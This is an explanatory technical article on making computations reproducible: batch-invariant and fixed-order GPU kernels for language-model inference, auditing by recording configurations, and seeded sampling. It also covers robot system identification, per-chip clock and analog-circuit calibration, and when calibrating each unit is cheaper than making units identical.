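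- **Matrix multiplication** uses one block size and one matrix instruction for every batch size, and never splits a sum between cores. If the output has 1,024 rows and columns and each core computes a block of 128 by 128, there are only 64 blocks, so an A100 would leave 44 of its 108 cores idle.
- **Attention** combines information from all the earlier tokens, so its sums grow with the text, and a single core would take too long. The usual kernels choose the number of pieces that keeps the GPU busy, such as four pieces of 250 for 1,000 tokens. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of a piece instead. With a size of 256, it always uses three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

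Attention also has to give the same result whether the engine processes a text all at once or in parts. Suppose the engine has stored results for 80 tokens, 48 new ones arrive, and the kernel works in blocks of 32. The kernel needs five blocks if it handles the two groups separately (three for the old tokens and two for the new) but only four if it handles all 128 together, so the order of addition changes. Thinking Machines solved this by storing the new tokens' results with the old ones before calculating attention.

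The measured slowdowns vary widely. Thinking Machines generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model. This took 26 seconds with the default kernels, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved attention kernel. *IsoMoE* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a loss of up to 52% of throughput in the deterministic mode of SGLang, another inference engine. But Cankaya notes that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 report negligible overhead when generating text with their own batch-invariant kernels. The slowdown therefore probably comes more from immature software than from the fixed order itself.

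A single setting now turns on batch invariance in vLLM. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta version and lists support for Nvidia GPUs from the A100's generation onwards, three generations of AMD's Instinct GPUs, and Intel GPUs. Each supported GPU type gives the same results at every batch size, but an AMD GPU's results may still differ from an Nvidia GPU's.

### The same answer on one GPU or eight

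Batch-invariant kernels don't control how the grouping of a sum changes when more GPUs share it. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, fix this with a binary tree. If a sum has eight blocks, the order is always

((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + ((5 + 6) + (7 + 8)).

One GPU can compute the whole expression, two GPUs can each compute one half, or four GPUs can each compute one pair, so the grouping never changes.

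The tests covered 12 configurations, combining one, two, four or eight GPUs with three batch sizes. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model Qwen3-8B gave an average of 12 different answers per problem with ordinary kernels, 7.9 with batch-invariant kernels and exactly one with the tree added. With both, answers took 22% to 63% longer than with ordinary kernels. Batch invariance accounted for 10 to 33 percentage points of this and the tree for 5 to 30.

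Zhang and colleagues also used the tree to remove the mismatch between a training engine on one GPU layout and an inference engine on another. After reinforcement learning with both the tree and batch-invariant kernels, a small model solved 73% of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 68% with the kernels alone and 60% with neither.

### Higher precision, and agreement across GPU types

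Using 32-bit arithmetic throughout makes differences rare on any GPU, but according to Yuan and colleagues it doubles memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. They therefore propose *LayerCast*, which stores most weights in 16 bits and converts each layer's weights to 32 bits just before using them. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference, and fewer than 3.4% of its answers differed between configurations in their tests.

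LayerCast saves storage but little time, because the GPU still has to read a 32-bit copy of the weights for every token. It also doesn't guarantee identical results across GPU types, because each type still adds numbers in its own order, though the differences are usually too small to matter.

Cooper and colleagues address both problems with *ReproFuse*. It reads the 16-bit weights and widens them inside the processor, so no 32-bit copy passes through memory. It uses ordinary multiply-and-add instructions, whose results an international standard specifies to the last bit, instead of the GPU's matrix units, whose internal arithmetic differs between generations. It adds numbers in an order that depends only on the shape of the matrices. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

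These fixed-order kernels, whose results matched on the A100, L40S and H100, cover the linear layers, which account for most of a model's arithmetic. Attention and several smaller operations still used each GPU's own kernels, so the scores behind the chosen tokens matched exactly at 98.4% of positions between the A100 and the L40S, but at only 9.6% when one of the GPUs was an H100. Even so, the generated text differed on only one problem, and the final answer there was the same. Cooper and colleagues traced that difference to the attention calculation.

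| Method | Same bits at any batch size? | Same bits on any number of GPUs? | Same bits on different GPU types? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Yes | No | No |
| Batch-invariant kernels with a fixed tree | Yes | Yes, for 1, 2, 4 or 8 | No |
| LayerCast | No, but texts rarely differ | No, but texts rarely differ | No, but texts rarely differ |
| ReproFuse | Linear layers, up to a batch of 64 | Tested only on single GPUs | Linear layers only |

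Guaranteeing that a whole model gives the same results on different GPU types would require every operation, including attention, to follow ReproFuse's rules. Verde (2025), a system for checking machine-learning computations, includes a library of operations meant to give the same results on all hardware. Agreement between vendors is harder because both their chips and their software differ, and Cooper and colleagues call it an open problem.

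Giving up the matrix units also slows computation. An A100's ordinary units have about a sixteenth of the peak speed of its matrix units in bfloat16. The slowdown matters less when a model generates text for a few users, because reading the weights then takes most of the time, and more when it processes long prompts.

Fixing the order of arithmetic can leave a system's speed unchanged if the extra work runs on a device that is often idle. Gu and colleagues studied machines that keep some experts of a mixture-of-experts model on the GPU and the rest on the CPU. In a fast mode without fixed arithmetic, moving experts between the two changed at least 159 of 160 answers to mathematics problems, and about one in ten final results. They then made the GPU repeat the CPU's arithmetic step by step. One CPU instruction has no GPU equivalent, but its 16-bit input has only 65,536 possible values, so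 the GPU looks up the result in a table. All 160 answers became identical, with no measurable loss of speed, because the GPU had already been spending much of its time waiting for the CPU.

### Keeping a record instead

An auditor may not need uniform kernels. Cankaya points out that the usual kernels repeat their results exactly if someone recreates the configuration. Most of the configuration stays fixed while a service runs, so the operator only has to record one number at each step, the batch size.

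The auditor doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPU types on an ordinary processor, and used it to predict the exact bits of a 4-billion-parameter model's calculations. The method in *Hawkeye* could serve the same purpose. Imitating a GPU this way is much slower than using one, so it suits spot checks better than routine use. It also fails for the few kernels that add numbers in whatever order the cores finish, one of which Cankaya found among the kernels for models with compressed weights.

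### Does determinism hide what a model can do?

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against making identical output the goal. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so a single fixed answer reveals little about the others. They report that tests with one deterministic answer per prompt underestimate how often models fail on reworded instructions. Such tests also miss rare but dangerous answers and abilities that appear only over repeated attempts. Methods that compare several lines of reasoning lose accuracy when every line is the same.

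These are good reasons to sample many answers, and batch-invariant kernels still allow it. To sample a token, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and uses the probabilities to turn it into a token. The random numbers come from a *seed*, a starting value that anyone can record. You can therefore get different answers by changing the seed and reproduce any of them by reusing its seed. vLLM's examples for batch invariance and Zhang and colleagues' tests of their kernels both use random sampling with a seed.

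Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee the same output unless the arithmetic is also reproducible. Suppose the first token on the list has a probability of 0.498 at one batch size and 0.497 at another, and the random number is 0.4975. The software then picks the first token at the first batch size and the second at the other.

The combination is especially useful for studying the rare dangerous answers that worry Joshi and colleagues. If a model gives such an answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who runs 3,000 different seeds has a 95% chance of getting at least one, and can then reproduce it exactly. Rounding noise is a poor substitute for sampling, because it changes a token only when two candidates are nearly tied.

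Joshi and colleagues also distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise, so the disagreement is smaller than their title suggests. They define bitwise determinism as excluding sampling, and they object to the two together. Their strongest argument is about throughput. If a deterministic mode halves it, the same GPUs could produce twice as many samples without that mode. Using the faster kernels and sampling more is probably better for measuring a model's average accuracy, but reproducing a particular answer requires either the slower deterministic kernels or a full record of the configuration.

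### Measuring each robot

Nobody can fix the friction in a robot's joints by rewriting software, so robot engineers usually measure it. *System identification* means choosing the values in a model of the robot that best reproduce its recorded movements. For an arm that covers a fraction c of each commanded distance u, the best estimate from several test movements d is

c = Σ (u × d) / Σ u²,

and if each measurement has a random error of size σ, the estimate has a standard error of σ / √(Σ u²). Ten test movements of 10 mm, measured to within 1 mm, give c to within about 0.03. For an arm that covers 60%, this means an error of about half a millimetre in a 10 mm movement. Ten movements of 30 mm would reduce the error to about 0.2 mm in the same time.

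The test movements have to reveal the property that matters. The torque at a joint is roughly inertia × acceleration + friction. At constant speed the inertia term is zero, so slow, steady movements reveal friction but not inertia.

A policy can also do the measuring itself while it works. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) describe such a method for a four-legged robot in *RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots*. Training takes place in simulation and has two stages:

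1. A policy learns to walk while the simulator supplies the robot's true properties ξ, such as its load, friction and motor strength, which a small network compresses into a short list of numbers z.
2. A second network learns to estimate z from the last half-second of motion, by minimizing the average of (estimate − z)².

On the real robot, the second network replaces the simulator's information and keeps updating its estimate. In simulated tests, this policy succeeded in about 74% of trials, compared with 62% for a single policy trained to tolerate all the variations and 76% for a policy given the true properties. New robots need no calibration session. However, the method can recognize only the kinds of variation that were simulated and that affect the robot's sensors. It would miss a constant offset in a joint sensor.

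If a separate calibration session is necessary, it can be short. The adapter for the Franka arm needed less than a minute of movement, and matching a simulator to ANYmal's legs required about 20 seconds of data.

### Adjusting chips after manufacture

Manufacturers can calibrate even clocked digital chips to make them run faster. A signal has to travel from one storage element to the next within one clock period, so the slowest step limits the speed. Suppose that, on one particular chip, a signal needs 10 nanoseconds for one step and 8 for the next. The period then has to be 10 nanoseconds. If the storage element between the two steps receives each clock tick 1 nanosecond late, a 9-nanosecond period leaves 10 nanoseconds for the first step and 8 for the second, and the chip can run 11% faster.

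*Post-Fabrication Clock-Timing Adjustment Using Genetic Algorithms* (Takahashi et al., 2006) describes chips with adjustable delays in their clock lines, which a genetic algorithm sets on each finished chip. It reports clock frequencies up to 25% higher. The best delays differ from chip to chip, but every chip still computes the same answers, so programs remain portable.

Calibration can also adapt a chip to changes in its surroundings. In *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (2004), Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues evolved analog circuits at room temperature on a reprogrammable transistor chip from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. They heated the chip with a jet of hot air until each circuit stopped working properly, then ran the evolutionary search again at that temperature. A typical search took about 20 seconds.

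One of the circuits was a filter that should pass a 1 kHz tone and weaken a 10 kHz tone:

| Circuit and temperature | Output at 1 kHz, relative to input | Relative output, 1 kHz compared with 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| Original circuit at 27 °C | 1.5 | 5.4 times as large |
| Original circuit at 230 °C | 0.25 | 1.6 times as large |
| New circuit, evolved at 230 °C | 1.1 | 2.2 times as large |

The search recovered most of the signal but only a small part of the filtering. A rectifier circuit recovered better, with an error score of about 4,500 at room temperature and 6,000 after a new search at 280 °C, while random circuits averaged 100,000. Above 280 °C the chip's switches no longer responded to their settings, so no search could help. The computer that ran the search stayed at room temperature, which might not be possible in a spacecraft on a hot planet.

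### Choosing between them

Suppose each of N units needs k calibrations over its life, at a cost of c each. Making the units alike costs a fixed amount F for design, plus lost performance worth s on each unit. Calibration is cheaper if

k × c < F/N + s.

If F is $1 million, s is $50 and calibrating each unit over its lifetime costs $200, calibration is cheaper for up to about 6,700 units. When N is very large, F/N is close to zero, and the choice depends on whether calibration costs more than the performance it recovers is worth. A 20-second search on each of a million chips would occupy one test machine for 231 days, which may be too expensive for a low-priced chip. A thousand robots that calibrate themselves for a minute a day lose only 0.07% of their time, but if a technician had to spend half an hour on each robot, one round of calibration would take 500 hours.

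| Consideration | Favours making instances alike | Favours calibrating each unit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | Many units share the design cost | Few units |
| Cost of calibration | Needs a technician or long training | Automatic and quick |
| Drift | Too fast for repeated calibration | Slow, or the unit adapts during use |
| Copying and auditing | Others must copy the solution or reproduce its outputs exactly | Similar behaviour is enough |
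| Performance given up | Small | Large |

Calibrating individual chips to make a digital program's answers match is pointless, because healthy chips of the same type already agree. *EigenAI* therefore recommends using a single GPU architecture where results must match, which is simpler than using special kernels across different types. For robots, making every joint and sensor precise enough for delicate work would usually be far more expensive than calibrating each robot with a minute of test movements.

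The choice is least clear for analog chips. Calibration improves accuracy, but if it changes the network's weights, each chip ends up with its own version of the network. An auditor then has to examine every version, and a chip that drifts needs a new one from time to time.

A design can avoid much of this by confining calibration to a small layer beneath a shared solution. Takahashi's delays sit beneath the chip's logic, and the Franka adapter sits beneath a policy shared by every arm. The owner can copy the policy unchanged, and an auditor investigating why one arm missed needs only that policy and a record of the adapter's few parameters at the time.
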